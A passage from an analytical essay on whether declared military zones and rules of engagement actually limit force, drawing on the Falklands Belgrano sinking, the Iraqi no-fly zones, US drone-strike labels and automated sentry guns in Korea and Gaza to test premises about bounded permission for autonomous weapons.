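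The Belgrano's captain, Hector Bonzo, also thought the sinking was justified. In a television documentary that MercoPress (2004) reported on, he said his ship had gone south to attack, not merely to patrol, and that his crew had known they must be ready to attack or be attacked. According to EJIL: Talk!, he also confirmed that the ship's change of direction was a temporary manoeuvre and that he had orders to attack the British fleet wherever he found it.

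Much of the public understood the zone as a promise not to attack outside it. A former committee member of the Anglo-Argentine Society recalled in the *New Statesman* that the sinking almost divided the committee along national lines. The writer saw the attack as a callous political move, partly because the ship was outside the zone. The first notice had sounded like a limit even to some lawyers. Colonel G.I.A.D. Draper wrote in an April 1982 letter to *The Times*, cited by Sivakumaran, that such a zone would restrict the Royal Navy more than the law required.

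The government encouraged this reading. John Nott, the defence secretary, first said the Belgrano had been "closing on elements of our task force", which invited people to judge the attack by the ship's course. When it emerged that the ship had been sailing the other way, the sinking looked like a broken promise. Thatcher later wrote that the ship's precise position and course were irrelevant because there were indications that it posed a threat. The statement of 7 May raised similar doubts. If Britain had always been free to attack warships outside the zone, it is not obvious why it needed to say so five days after sinking one. Sivakumaran thinks the statement was probably a clarification in response to criticism, while George Politakis, whom he cites, suspects it was an attempt to legitimise the sinking afterwards.

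Some critics argue that the sinking was illegal whatever the zone meant. *Belgrano Papers* points out that Britain never declared war and justified its campaign as self-defence under the UN Charter, and argues that this ruled out attacks beyond the zone on ships that had not attacked the task force. *Against the fog, the law* (Besson, 2026), an Argentine legal analysis, calls the sinking a possible war crime. The lack of a declaration is a weak argument, because the Geneva Conventions apply to any armed conflict between states, declared or not. The self-defence argument is stronger, because a state acting in self-defence may use only necessary and proportionate force. EJIL: Talk! accepts that test and finds that Britain met it, because British intelligence had intercepted a message showing that the cruiser was to join other ships inside the zone for a pincer attack. The Independent's *Sinking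 the Belgrano* reports a War Cabinet member's account that Chile intercepted the Argentine orders.

If either account is right, Britain had specific evidence of a threat, which is stronger support than many boundary widenings have. But the warning of 23 April applied to an "approach", and the Belgrano was sailing away. Thatcher's position makes sense only if a ship can count as approaching because of what its commanders intend to do later. Britain alone judged those intentions, using intelligence that outsiders could not check.

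### What the law says about zones

Navies came to fear exclusion zones during the two world wars. In 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone and set out to destroy every enemy merchant ship in it. It warned that neutral ships might be hit by mistake, and its navy sank many of them. In January 1940 the German command authorised its submarines to sink ships without warning in parts of the North Sea and near the British coast, with exceptions for ships from a few countries.

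Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded those submarines, faced trial at Nuremberg after the war. His lawyer argued that earlier practice had made such zones lawful, but the tribunal disagreed. A 1936 protocol on submarine warfare barred warships from sinking a merchant ship before putting its crew and passengers in safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. The states that agreed to the protocol knew about the zones of the First World War and made no exception for them. The tribunal therefore ruled that Dönitz's order to sink neutral ships in the zones without warning violated the protocol. However, the judges did not base his sentence on this violation, because Britain had ordered its own submarines to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific.

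The *San Remo Manual*, a text on naval warfare that a group of experts completed in 1994, gives the clearest modern statement of the law on exclusion zones. It says that a state at war "cannot be absolved of its duties under international humanitarian law" by establishing a zone, and that the same law applies inside the zone and outside it. The state should make the zone no larger and keep it no longer than military necessity requires, declare it publicly, and provide safe passage for neutral ships where they need it. The manual is not a treaty, but Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia have adopted its approach in their own military manuals. Guidance for the US Navy likewise states that a protected ship does not lose its protection "by crossing an imaginary line drawn in the ocean".

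These rules protect a neutral tanker that strays into a zone, but not an enemy warship outside one, which was already a lawful target. Declaring a zone therefore does not change which ships a navy may lawfully attack. A deployer that wants its boundary to be binding needs something other than the law on exclusion zones to make it so.

### How a zone turns into a free-fire zone

Identifying a ship at sea is difficult, especially for a submarine or an aircraft relying on radar. The naval lawyer D.P. O'Connell, whom Sivakumaran quotes, thought that the only purpose of declaring a war zone was to avoid this difficulty "by supposing all contacts to be hostile". Once warnings have driven most neutral ships away, the ones that remain probably are hostile, and a commander who expects a missile at any moment may stop checking them. Sivakumaran criticizes this practice in several wars because it turns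 a probability into a fixed rule.

One American writer defended Iraq's attacks inside an exclusion zone during the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88. The writer argued that neutral ships stayed out, so Iraqi forces could assume that any large radar return was a tanker carrying Iranian oil, but also recorded that Iraq had hit a shrimp trawler there. Like the farmer in a free-fire zone, the trawler's crew depended for their safety on whether a general assumption about everyone in the area was correct.

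Even the *San Remo Manual* says in its explanatory notes that a state might be more likely to presume that ships in its zone without permission are there for hostile purposes. Sivakumaran regrets this passage. He accepts that a ship's presence may be evidence that it is hostile, but thinks the navy must still do everything feasible to check, and should control the ship's movements or order it to leave before considering an attack.

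Britain's total exclusion zone could also have led to attacks on civilian ships, since its wording declared any unauthorised ship hostile. EJIL: Talk! criticises that wording for this reason, but reports that British forces attacked only military targets inside the zone. British aircraft circled or buzzed Argentine merchant vessels to make them leave. The forces did attack a fishing trawler, the Narwal, but it had been reporting the positions of British warships and had a naval detachment on board. The British crews were more careful than the notice required. Argentina, by contrast, attacked the Hercules, a Liberian tanker on a voyage unconnected with the war, about 500 miles from the islands, although its declarations were directed only at British vessels.

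### Who could enforce the limit

In the Lords debate of November 1984, Lord Grimond asked whether the zone had been a guarantee to Argentina, or only an instruction to British commanders not to attack outside it without political approval. Trefgarne did not answer directly and offered to send him a copy of the notices. The evidence fits the second description better. Conqueror followed the Belgrano for a day without firing because its orders did not yet allow an attack outside the zone.

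Woodward may also have tested the restriction from within the navy. According to Naval Gazing's *The Falklands War Part 8* (2018), an amateur naval history, he ordered Conqueror to sink the cruiser although he lacked the authority. Someone intercepted the order before it reached the submarine, and the chief of the defence staff took the matter to ministers. Thatcher's letter mentions only a request. If Naval Gazing's version is right, the restriction held because people above Woodward could stop his order.

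The limit did not hold against the ministers, who could change it at a single meeting. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* (2012), an archive entry for the official record, lists eight people at that meeting, all ministers, officers or officials. Premise 4 was satisfied in a narrow sense, since Conqueror attacked only after the rules allowed it. But complying with a limit does little to restrain attacks if the people in charge can change it before each one.

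People outside the government had little chance to object. Trefgarne told the Lords that rules of engagement were classified, and that Britain had not told Argentina or the Security Council about the change. In a written statement in Hansard (1984), the government maintained that the warning of 23 April had met its obligations. Lord Hatch, a Labour peer, said that the foreign secretary and the attorney general had both put concerns about the change in writing, but Trefgarne did not address this. The secrecy had a good military reason. Lord Annan argued that revealing the change would have endangered the task force. An enemy that knows where a navy will not shoot can gather its own ships there. For the same reason, a deployer at war will seldom want to promise to fight only inside its zone.

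A declared context limits the deployer only if the declaration says so and someone else can enforce it. Each British notice left room for action elsewhere, and Argentina could enforce a narrower reading only with its own navy. Sivakumaran finds that declaring zones did not contain the fighting in the Iran–Iraq War either. About 15 per cent of Iraq's attacks on merchant ships took place outside its zones.

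Having outsiders draw the boundary is not enough either. In October 1939 the neutral American republics declared a zone around their continent, extending about 300 miles out to sea, where countries at war were not to commit hostile acts. In December the German warship Graf Spee entered it while fighting British warships. When the republics protested, Britain, France and Germany each replied that the zone could not bind them without their consent.

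### Zones in the war with Iran

The closest recent parallel is from the war between the United States and Iran. On 28 February 2026 the US Navy declared a warning zone covering the Persian Gulf, the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf of Oman and the North Arabian Sea. The Navy advised merchant ships to stay at least 30 nautical miles from naval vessels and said it could not guarantee their safety, according to Konrad (2026), in *U.S. Navy Declares Maritime Warning Zone Across Persian Gulf*. UKMTO (2026), a British service that advises merchant shipping, says that armed forces may set up such zones to reduce the risk of attacking someone by mistake. Four days later, far outside the zone, a US submarine sank the Iranian frigate Dena about 20 nautical miles off Sri Lanka, killing at least 87 sailors. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the ship "thought it was safe in international waters".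 Kraska (2026), in *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law*, argues that the frigate was a lawful target even beyond the theatre of combat, and Just Security agrees about its location. An attack so far from the Gulf still surprised many observers, according to Parker (2026), in *US sank an Iranian warship and didn't rescue survivors*. The Dena's crew had less reason than the Belgrano's to treat the zone as a limit, because the American warning was advice to merchant ships and did not specify where Iranian warships were at risk.

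Both sides have since announced further restrictions. According to Aaj News' *US military to enforce blockade in Gulf of Oman, Arabian Sea* (2026), the United States began a blockade of Iran's coast in April, under which it would intercept, divert or capture ships of any flag that entered or left the area without authorisation. MarineLink's *Iran Raises Stakes with Gulf Exclusion Zone and Missile Warning* (2026) reported that in September a senior Iranian official threatened an exclusion zone across the Persian Gulf as far as the blockade line. By November the United States had extended its blockade to ships that load Iranian cargo at sea, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Naval Blockade Now Covers Vessels That Load Iranian Cargo at Sea* (2026).

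## Changing the rules inside a zone: the no-fly zones over Iraq

Premise 5, which requires good evidence for any widening, needs a longer test than the Falklands fighting, which lasted about ten weeks. The no-fly zones over Iraq lasted almost twelve years. In a no-fly zone, an outside power forbids a state's aircraft to fly and enforces the ban. During those years the United States and its allies moved one zone's boundary and loosened the rules on what their aircraft could attack. Human pilots fired the weapons, but their commanders had standing permission to strike some kinds of target without asking ministers each time, and that permission could be widened in the same ways as a machine's.

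### The zones and their purpose

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991, Shia Muslims in southern Iraq and Kurds in the north rose against Saddam Hussein. His forces crushed both uprisings, partly with helicopter gunships, which the ceasefire still let him fly. *Southern Iraq*, a US Air Force history (Jamieson, 2015), estimates that his forces killed 20,000 Shia. On 5 April the UN Security Council passed Resolution 688, which demanded an end to the repression. The next day the United States, Britain and France began a relief operation for Kurdish refugees and closed the airspace north of the 36th parallel to Iraqi aircraft. In August 1992, after a UN rapporteur raised concerns about attacks on the Shia of the southern marshes, the three countries also closed the airspace south of the 32nd parallel.

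President George H. W. Bush cited Resolution 688 when he announced the southern zone. But the resolution does not mention zones, and the Council did not pass it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the part that allows it to authorise force. In *Iraq*, the British Ministry of Defence (2009) concedes that the resolution therefore could not authorise military action. Britain relied instead on "overwhelming humanitarian necessity" and treated the resolution as support for that argument.

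According to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the later war, the government's law officers accepted the British argument only on three conditions. There had to be convincing evidence of extreme distress on a large scale, there had to be no practicable alternative to force, and the force had to be "strictly limited in time and scope" to relieving that distress. The first permission therefore had a stated purpose and standard of evidence, unlike the free-fire zones in Vietnam.

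The zones protected people less than they were meant to. Sarah Graham-Brown, writing for MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, points out that the northern zone left out Sulaimaniya, the largest city under Kurdish control. In the south, Iraqi artillery kept shelling the marshes, and she concludes that the zone there never made civilians safer. British intelligence gave the zones more credit, judging in December 2000 that they had, together with international monitoring, "constrained but not prevented" persecution, and that Iraq would use aircraft against the Shia again if the southern patrols stopped.

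### Moving the line

The boundary moved once, in September 1996. Iraqi troops had entered Irbil, a Kurdish city in the north, at the request of one of two warring Kurdish parties. President Clinton responded with cruise missiles and extended the southern zone from the 32nd parallel to the 33rd, about 110 kilometres further north. According to Jamieson, the extension deprived Iraq of two air bases and a large training range, and brought the zone close to the suburbs of Baghdad.

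An Iraqi attack in the north is an odd reason to extend a zone in the south. The Iraq Inquiry instead links the extension to missile sites above the 32nd parallel that had targeted coalition aircraft, and dates it about two weeks later. Whether the aim was to punish Iraq for the attack or to protect the patrols, neither reason concerns the safety of the people who lived between the two parallels, which was supposed to be what justified a zone. The extension may still have done some good, since the Ministry of Defence records that Iraqi forces then withdrew from the Kurdish north.

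France refused to enforce the extension, and its aircraft kept turning back at the 32nd parallel. It left the northern operation at the end of 1996, saying the mission no longer had a direct humanitarian element, and suspended its part in the southern one in December 1998. These decisions limited what French pilots did, but the zone stayed at its new size, and the withdrawals removed the one partner that had objected.

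### Loosening the rules

The larger change was to the rules for pilots, not to the zones' boundaries. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox because Iraq was obstructing UN weapons inspectors. Iraq then stopped recognising the zones and began firing on the patrols regularly. Until then, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War Before the War* (2004), coalition aircraft had usually hit back only at the site that had attacked them. On 27 January 1999 the Clinton administration revised the rules of engagement so that pilots could attack a wider range of air defences. In February a Pentagon spokesman listed command centres, relay stations and some intelligence sites among the targets.

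The Iraq Inquiry sets out the British rules as they stood in 2001. They sorted attacks into graded "Response Options". Under the first, an aircraft could respond immediately to an Iraqi threat, though not necessarily by attacking the weapon responsible. The next two allowed an attack on a target chosen before the threat, either later the same day or on the next day of patrols. Another allowed pre-emptive attacks, for example on mobile missile launchers that Iraq tended to move before anyone could respond. Any other attack needed a minister's approval.

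Figures that Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, gave Parliament show that the targets attacked often differed from the threats that prompted the attacks (Hansard, 2000). Just over half of the threats to coalition aircraft in the southern zone between December 1998 and May 2000 were Iraqi aircraft entering the zone, and nearly all the rest were gunfire or missiles. Yet 95 per cent of the targets attacked were ground-based air defences. An Iraqi pilot who briefly entered the zone could therefore prompt an attack on a radar station that had played no part in any threat that day.

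Bombing increased steeply. Hoon said that British aircraft had released 2.5 tons of ordnance over the southern zone between August 1992 and mid-December 1998, and 78 tons in the next 17 months, which raised the monthly average from a few hundredths of a ton to about five tons. British records are not fully consistent, since according to an answer in Hansard (2003) the RAF released nothing from 1992 until Desert Fox, but the increase was large on either account. The coalition as a whole released 379.5 tons in 1999, 155 in 2000 and 107 in 2001 (Hansard, 2002).

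Part of the increase came from Iraqi fire, which had caused the patrols little trouble for most of the earlier period. The new rules then determined how far the response to each incident could go. Outsiders could not easily tell how much each had contributed, because the government kept the rules secret. When the MP Menzies Campbell asked in 2002 what had changed since 1998, the minister replied that there had been "minor adjustments" and withheld the details for reasons of operational security.

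Iraq claimed that attacks in the zones killed 323 civilians and injured 960 between December 1998 and the beginning of 2001, according to MERIP. Britain called many such claims exaggerated or false. It said that Iraq had reported deaths on days when no coalition aircraft flew, and that Iraqi shells falling back on towns had caused some of the casualties. These are good reasons to distrust the Iraqi total, but a Foreign Office official told the attorney general in January 2001 that the government could not "make any sensible estimate" of the number killed. The official also said that the true figure was probably much smaller than Iraq's.

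The rules also tightened in some ways. From November 2000 a British commander could not order one of these attacks if he expected civilian casualties, and by March 2001 British forces were referring upwards any target where the risk to civilian buildings was more than low. Each response was also limited to six targets, and attacks were limited to four in seven days. But ministers could lift a limit when asked. Hansard records that British commanders in the south asked to exceed their delegated authority once before Desert Fox and four times in the 17 months after it, and that London agreed every time. Five requests are too few to prove that approval was automatic, and commanders may have asked only when they had a strong case.

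### The attorney general's question

In early 2001 someone in the British government asked for almost exactly what premise 5 requires. Iraq had moved its radars north towards Baghdad, outside the southern zone, and connected them by fibre-optic cable to missile batteries inside the zone. The Ministry of Defence calculated that a pilot might have five or six seconds' warning of a missile in the worst case. The United States proposed to attack five sites north of the 33rd parallel, with British aircraft in support.

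Lord Williams, the attorney general, would approve this only if the Foreign Office assured him that, without the zones, there would be oppression on the scale of 1991 and 1992. This meant the evidence for continuing had to be as strong as the evidence for starting. The Iraq Inquiry reproduces the responses. Officials wrote to one another that they could not honestly give such an assurance. John Sawers, the prime minister's foreign policy adviser, called a letter from Williams's office "utterly unreasonable" and its standard "ludicrously high", and Tony Blair wrote "Unbelievable" on Sawers's note.

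After several drafts, the officials settled on a weaker claim, that there was "an unacceptably high risk" of such a crisis. Williams accepted on 12 February that the zones were still justified on balance, but he called the judgement "a very fine one" and said the case for the southern zone looked weaker than a year earlier. He also said the humanitarian argument could not justify force for other purposes, such as punishing Saddam or protecting neighbouring states. Sawers told Blair that Williams had "finally backed down", but admitted in the same note that the southern zone "scarcely meets the criteria". The attack went ahead on 16 February.

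Williams had some influence. The government postponed the attack twice, and officials had to write down an assessment they would otherwise have left vague. But he was reviewing his own government's operation just before its first meeting with a new American president, and his colleagues treated the missing evidence mainly as a problem with the attorney general.

Meanwhile, American officials described the zones in terms Williams had ruled out. The head of US Central Command told Congress in 2001 that one purpose of the zones was to keep clear the air routes needed for "an expanded war against Iraq". Phillip Gibbons, a US Air Force officer, quotes this testimony in the Washington Institute's *U.S. No-Fly Zones in Iraq* (2002) and concludes that the military objectives no longer emphasised protecting Kurds and Shia.

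### Operation Southern Focus

From June 2002 the coalition used patrols of the southern zone to dismantle Iraq's air defences, under a plan called Southern Focus. By the time the invasion began in March 2003, its aircraft had dropped 606 bombs on 391 targets. The targets included anti-aircraft guns, missile sites, early-warning radars, command centres and repeaters on the fibre-optic network.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had ordered the change and explained why at a briefing in September 2002. Striking back at individual guns had achieved so little that the coalition had stopped flying in the most dangerous areas. He then sent aircraft back there with permission to respond to attacks by hitting more valuable targets. General Peter Pace said at the same briefing that pilots now chose parts of Iraq's air defences that Iraq could not easily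 move. On this reasoning, a shot at a patrol was still dangerous, but it also gave the coalition an opportunity for a strike it wanted to make anyway.

Commanders also stretched the categories of target. *The Long View of No-Fly and No-Augmentation Zones* (Knights, 2003) describes attacks in early 2003 on anti-ship missiles, which let American aircraft carriers sail closer to Iraq, and on surface-to-surface missiles and artillery. In the south the coalition could cite Resolution 949 of 1994, which barred Iraq from using its forces there to threaten its neighbours. No such resolution covered the north, so the coalition classed missiles on the ground there as an "airborne" threat to the Kurds and attacked them under the no-fly ban on aircraft.

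Knights approves of this and sees the zones as a good way to prepare a battlefield. Jamieson gives three motives for Southern Focus, none of them humanitarian: to get the Iraqis used to seeing large numbers of aircraft so that they would not recognise the start of the war, to train the crews over the ground where they would fight, and to wear down the defences. General Michael Moseley, who ran the air campaign, later said the operation gave the overall commander "opportunities and options", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Iraq war 'began last year'* (2003).

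*The war before the war* (Smith, 2005) gives the harshest reading, arguing that the allies were trying to provoke Iraq into giving them a reason for war. Smith relies on the record of a British meeting in July 2002, where Hoon said the United States had begun "spikes of activity" to put pressure on the regime. He also cites a raid on 5 September, when more than a hundred aircraft took part in an attack on an airfield in the far west, which he says was meant to let special forces enter from Jordan unseen. The record supports the claim about pressure better than the claim about provocation. Peterson, who is as hostile to the bombing as Smith, puts the tonnage in context in *British Records on the Prewar Bombing of Iraq*. The coalition dropped about 210 tons on the southern zone in 2002, roughly twice as much as in 2001 but well below the total for 1999.

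### The coalition's reply

Moseley answered the critics by saying that Iraq could have stopped the bombing at any time. If its forces had stopped threatening or shooting at the aircraft, he said, "we would not have had to use force". Haag's *OIF veterans discuss lessons*, an Air Force account of a 2003 conference, reports that Moseley counted 651 Iraqi attacks during Southern Focus. Saddam had offered $14,000 to any unit that brought down an aircraft. The coalition let most attacks pass, responding about 60 times to 406 attacks in the first nine months of 2002.

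This is a serious reply, and it holds for the changes of 1999 as well. A pilot is entitled to defend himself, and moving the radars out of reach really did make the patrols more dangerous. It works less well as an account of how much force the coalition used. Monthly figures for the southern zone, from Hansard (2003), allow a rough check:

| Month | Threats to aircraft | Iraqi aircraft entering the zone | Coalition responses | Ordnance (tons) |
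|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 14 | 2 | 6 | 17.7 |
| November 2002 | 48 | 2 | 10 | 33.6 |
| December 2002 | 18 | 9 | 13 | 53.2 |
| January 2003 | 33 | 2 | 12 | 23.9 |

Iraqi threats peaked in November, but the coalition's response was heaviest in December, when it used over 50% more ordnance than in November despite facing fewer than half as many threats. Four months of figures prove little, and the extra incursions by Iraqi aircraft in December may explain some of the difference. Still, the figures fit the view that the coalition used Iraq's actions as the occasion for each attack but decided its size according to its own plans.

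The reply also leaves out why the aircraft were there. They flew over Iraq to protect civilians, Iraq shot at them, and the coalition loosened the rules to protect the aircraft. At each step the evidence was of danger to the patrols, which they faced because they were flying. Loosening the rules on that evidence would be acceptable if the humanitarian need were still as strong as ever, because then somebody would have to fly and would be entitled to do so safely. But the British government had been unable to satisfy its own attorney general that it was.

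### Drift without a decision: the Black Hawks

In all these cases someone decided to change the rules, but an accident in the northern zone shows that practice can change without a decision. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather, while a US radar plane was controlling the airspace. All 26 people on board died, including American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish staff.

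Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, examined the accident in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). The written order required fighters to search the zone by radar before other aircraft went in. The helicopter crews, who flew low and had separate work with the Kurds, had long been going in earlier without incident. The crews had their transponders set to a code meant for flights over Turkey and used a different radio frequency from the fighters. The F-15 pilots believed they were the first aircraft in the zone that morning. When they found two helicopters that did not answer correctly, they flew past to look, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, and fired.

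Snook calls the cause "practical drift", people's slow departure from written procedure. Planners write rules for a whole operation, assuming that its units will depend closely on one another. On most days the units hardly interact, and some of the rules are just a nuisance. Each unit adjusts them to suit its own work, and since the adjustments cause no trouble, newcomers learn them as normal practice. When the units do have to work together, each acts as though the others were still following the original rules.

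One could put more of the blame on the pilots, who misidentified the helicopters at close range, or on the radar crew, who had tracked the helicopters earlier and did not warn anyone. The only person the Air Force tried by court-martial was an officer from that crew, and the court acquitted him. Snook's explanation better accounts for why several competent people failed at once. It also exposes a gap in premise 5, which treats a change as something people propose and then justify, because nobody proposed this one. The safety of the fighters' permission to fire depended on the rule about who entered first, and that rule had lapsed in practice while the written order stayed the same.

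### Changing a label: "areas of active hostilities"

The United States later found a way to change the rules for a place by administrative decision alone. In May 2013 President Obama approved guidance on drone strikes and other lethal operations outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities". The executive branch decides which places that term covers, and the term does not come from the law of war. Where the guidance applied, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be unfeasible, and officials from several agencies reviewed the plans.

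These protections did not apply inside an area of active hostilities. The law of war still applied, but it does not require a threat to Americans or near certainty that civilians will be spared. The Obama administration gave the label to Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and to the Libyan city of Sirte for a campaign in 2016.

In early 2017 President Trump approved the label for parts of three provinces in Yemen, and at the end of March he approved it for parts of Somalia for at least 180 days. American forces had already been attacking armed groups in both countries under the stricter rules. General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded US forces in Africa, had asked for more flexibility so that he could act on targets faster, and he assured reporters that Somalia would not become a free-fire zone. Commanders could still apply the old standard of near certainty, but herders in southern Somalia were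 no longer guaranteed that protection. The change was meant to speed up American decisions, which had no bearing on how easily a drone crew could tell a herder from a fighter.

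## Weapons fixed in place: sentry guns and minefields

In Vietnam, the South Atlantic and Iraq, orders set the limits on force, and the people who gave the orders could change them at a meeting. The limits on a gun bolted to a tower look more dependable, because the gun can't move and its range is known. A buried mine is more limited still, because it harms only people who come near it. Premise 4 is that autonomous action stays inside the declared context. If fixing a weapon in place is enough to satisfy that premise, bounded permission should work best with sentry guns and minefields.

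### The guns in Korea

The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea is about 4 kilometres wide and 250 kilometres long. The South Korean company Samsung Techwin began developing a sentry gun for it, the SGR-A1, in 2006. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), the gun has three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that can spot a target two miles away by day and one mile at night. It can call out a warning and recognise gestures of surrender, such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands. Its light machine gun has a range of about 800 metres. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) reported that the software distinguishes people from animals.

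The Super aEgis II, made by another South Korean company, DoDAAM, is a heavier weapon. It weighs about 200 kilograms and carries either a 12.7 mm machine gun or an automatic grenade launcher, according to the military news site StrategyPage (2011). Its cameras can pick out a person at 3,000 metres by day and 2,200 metres at night.

The SGR-A1 detects intruders and issues warnings automatically, but accounts conflict on whether it can also fire without a human. Samsung has denied that it can, telling *Popular Science* in 2007 that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button. A spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". But Velez-Green cites a report for the US Office of Naval Research, the opinion of Ronald Arkin, and several news organisations, all of which credit the gun with an autonomous mode. He also quotes the leader of the Samsung team, Myung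 Ho Yoo, who said that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers that the robot must be able to make that decision. This inference relies heavily on the word "should", and an engineer could say the same about a gun with no autonomous mode.

Velez-Green concedes that outsiders cannot be sure, but adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to an autonomous mode if one existed. Human Rights Watch (2012) was campaigning against autonomous weapons and had good reason to present the gun as one, but described it only as a precursor that fires "if a human grants the command". South Korea probably has a person approve each shot, even if the gun can fire without approval.

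The Super aEgis II is a clearer case. DoDAAM's engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, and that customers had asked for safeguards because they worried about mistakes. An operator now has to enter a password before the gun will fire. Human approval is therefore a setting the company added on request, and an army could ask the company to remove it. People on the other side of the fence would not be able to see the change until the gun fired.

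### Presuming that anyone in the zone is an enemy

Velez-Green argues that a gun in the demilitarised zone doesn't need to tell soldiers from civilians. He writes that the zone is so heavily fortified that there are no civilians in it, and that most North Korean refugees avoid it by travelling through China, Laos and Thailand. Anyone who comes within range, he argues, can reasonably be presumed a combatant. He says Samsung therefore programmed the gun to identify any human in the zone as an enemy. Brehm quotes Yoo as saying, "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the gun then tries to identify the person by voice, using an access code.

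Velez-Green adds the condition that the gun must stand in what he calls a controlled environment, where civilians do not travel or an army can keep them out. He rejects the idea for the US-Mexico border, because most people who cross it illegally are no military threat. He also wants an operator nearby who can switch the gun off by radio or by hand, although he admits that this might not save the first innocent people the gun shot.

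The presumption that no civilians are present has a better basis in the Korean Demilitarized Zone than it had in Vietnam. The zone has been a barrier since 1953, so nobody is farming there because he missed a leaflet warning him to leave. But fewer than 200 South Koreans do live and farm under a military curfew in Daeseong-dong, a village in the southern half of the zone. The army knows where they are and can keep the guns away from them, so the village matters less as a danger than as an example of how easily a zone can be described as having no civilians when it has some.

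The people who do cross are harder to allow for. StrategyPage (2010) records two incursions by North Korean soldiers in 2006. Both times, South Korean troops fired and the intruders retreated. In 2009 a South Korean wanted by the police crossed to the North to escape arrest. Brehm mentions a North Korean soldier who walked across and defected in 2015. In June 2024 the South Korean military reported that about 20 North Korean soldiers, most of them carrying tools, had crossed the line in the middle of the zone, apparently by mistake. South Korean troops broadcast a warning and fired warning shots, and the soldiers went back.

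Only two of these five episodes were hostile. The list is too short and haphazard to yield a rate, but it exposes a weakness in the argument. An empty zone keeps the number of mistakes low because few people enter it, but its emptiness is much weaker evidence of whether a person who does enter is an enemy, and the gun must classify that person. South Korean planners seem to have expected some refugees. After a year-long test, they halted a plan to replace human guards with sensors and armed robots, partly because the sensors could not reliably detect refugees trying to cross, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008).

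A defector's chances depend on how well the gun recognises surrender. A North Korean soldier who leaves his post at night probably wears a uniform, may carry a rifle, and does not know the access code. If he hears the warning, understands it, and makes a gesture the software can recognise, the gun should not fire. If he is hurt, or lies down in the grass when he hears the shouted warning, the software has less evidence that he is surrendering. A human sentry would also have less evidence, but could shout again or fetch an officer.

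The law may also require more than a presumption. Brehm doubts that anyone can assume the rules for combat apply to a sentry gun, even on a border between states that are technically still at war. Guarding a quiet border is normally police work, and under human rights law the police may kill only when a person poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The closest parallel is the ceasefire line that has divided Cyprus since 1974. In cases about people shot there by Turkish forces, the European Court of Human Rights held that soldiers must judge each time whether lethal force is absolutely necessary, and that ignoring a warning, seeming to have a weapon or wearing an enemy uniform was not enough to justify it. One of the dead was a Greek Cypriot guard who had crossed the line to greet his Turkish counterpart. The Court has no authority over South Korea, where an invasion is a more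 serious prospect, but a gun that treats every human shape as hostile would not meet the Court's standard.

### Gaza: towers that stay put and a zone that grows

South Korea borrowed ideas for its unmanned towers from Israel, which began installing towers called Sentry Tech along the Gaza fence in the 2000s. Each is about 5 metres tall and has cameras, other sensors and a machine gun under an armoured cover. When the sensors detect an intruder, an operator at a central location opens the cover, brings out the gun and aims it using a camera. According to StrategyPage, towers with a 12.7 mm gun have a range of 2,000 metres, those with a 7.62 mm gun have a range of 800 metres, and 16 or 17 towers can cover the 51-kilometre border. That is about one tower every 3 kilometres.

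On this account, a person fires the gun. Brehm cites a 2008 report that Israel had linked remote-controlled guns, ground sensors and drones to create "automated kill zones" 1,500 metres deep. The report describes a network that detects people and helps an operator find them, although the phrase suggests guns that fire by themselves. There is no good evidence that the towers have ever fired autonomously. They are relevant here because the area in which people could expect to be shot was not fixed, even though the towers are.

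The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem said in 2006 that it suspected the army of classifying land near the fence as "killing zones", where soldiers could fire at anyone who entered. In May 2009 the army dropped leaflets telling residents to stay at least 300 metres from the fence, but the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights reported attacks on people up to about 1.5 kilometres inside it. A strip 300 metres deep along the whole border covers about 15 square kilometres, and one 1,500 metres deep covers about 77, a fifth of the Gaza Strip. The towers with the heavier gun can reach all of either strip, so the army did not have to move them to enforce the deeper one. If the reports are right, soldiers enforced a zone up to five times as deep as the one declared on the leaflets.

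According to Brehm, the limits of these areas were neither clearly marked nor fenced on the Gaza side, so residents could not be sure where the danger began. The areas also lay on Palestinian land, whereas East Germany had mined a strip of its own territory. B'Tselem calculated that they covered about 35 per cent of Gaza's farmable land. Palestinian fighters often attacked the patrols along the fence, killed or wounded some soldiers every year, and captured one in 2006. These attacks gave the army a serious reason to keep people away from the fence, but they were not evidence that the people who came near it were fighters, and farmers had an obvious reason to come.

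Some of the machines have since become mobile. The Jaguar, a six-wheeled robot with a 7.62 mm machine gun, can drive itself to a preset destination and avoid obstacles on the way, according to The Defense Post's *Israel Deploys Semi-Autonomous Machine Gun Robot to Gaza Border*. Fixed turrets have also been used in cities. In 2022 Israel installed one at a checkpoint in Hebron, a crowded city in the West Bank, that fires stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint*, a machine-written summary, describes it as firing autonomously but gives no evidence for this. Because a city checkpoint can't be called an empty strip, the case for a turret there has to rest on its milder ammunition and the person operating it.

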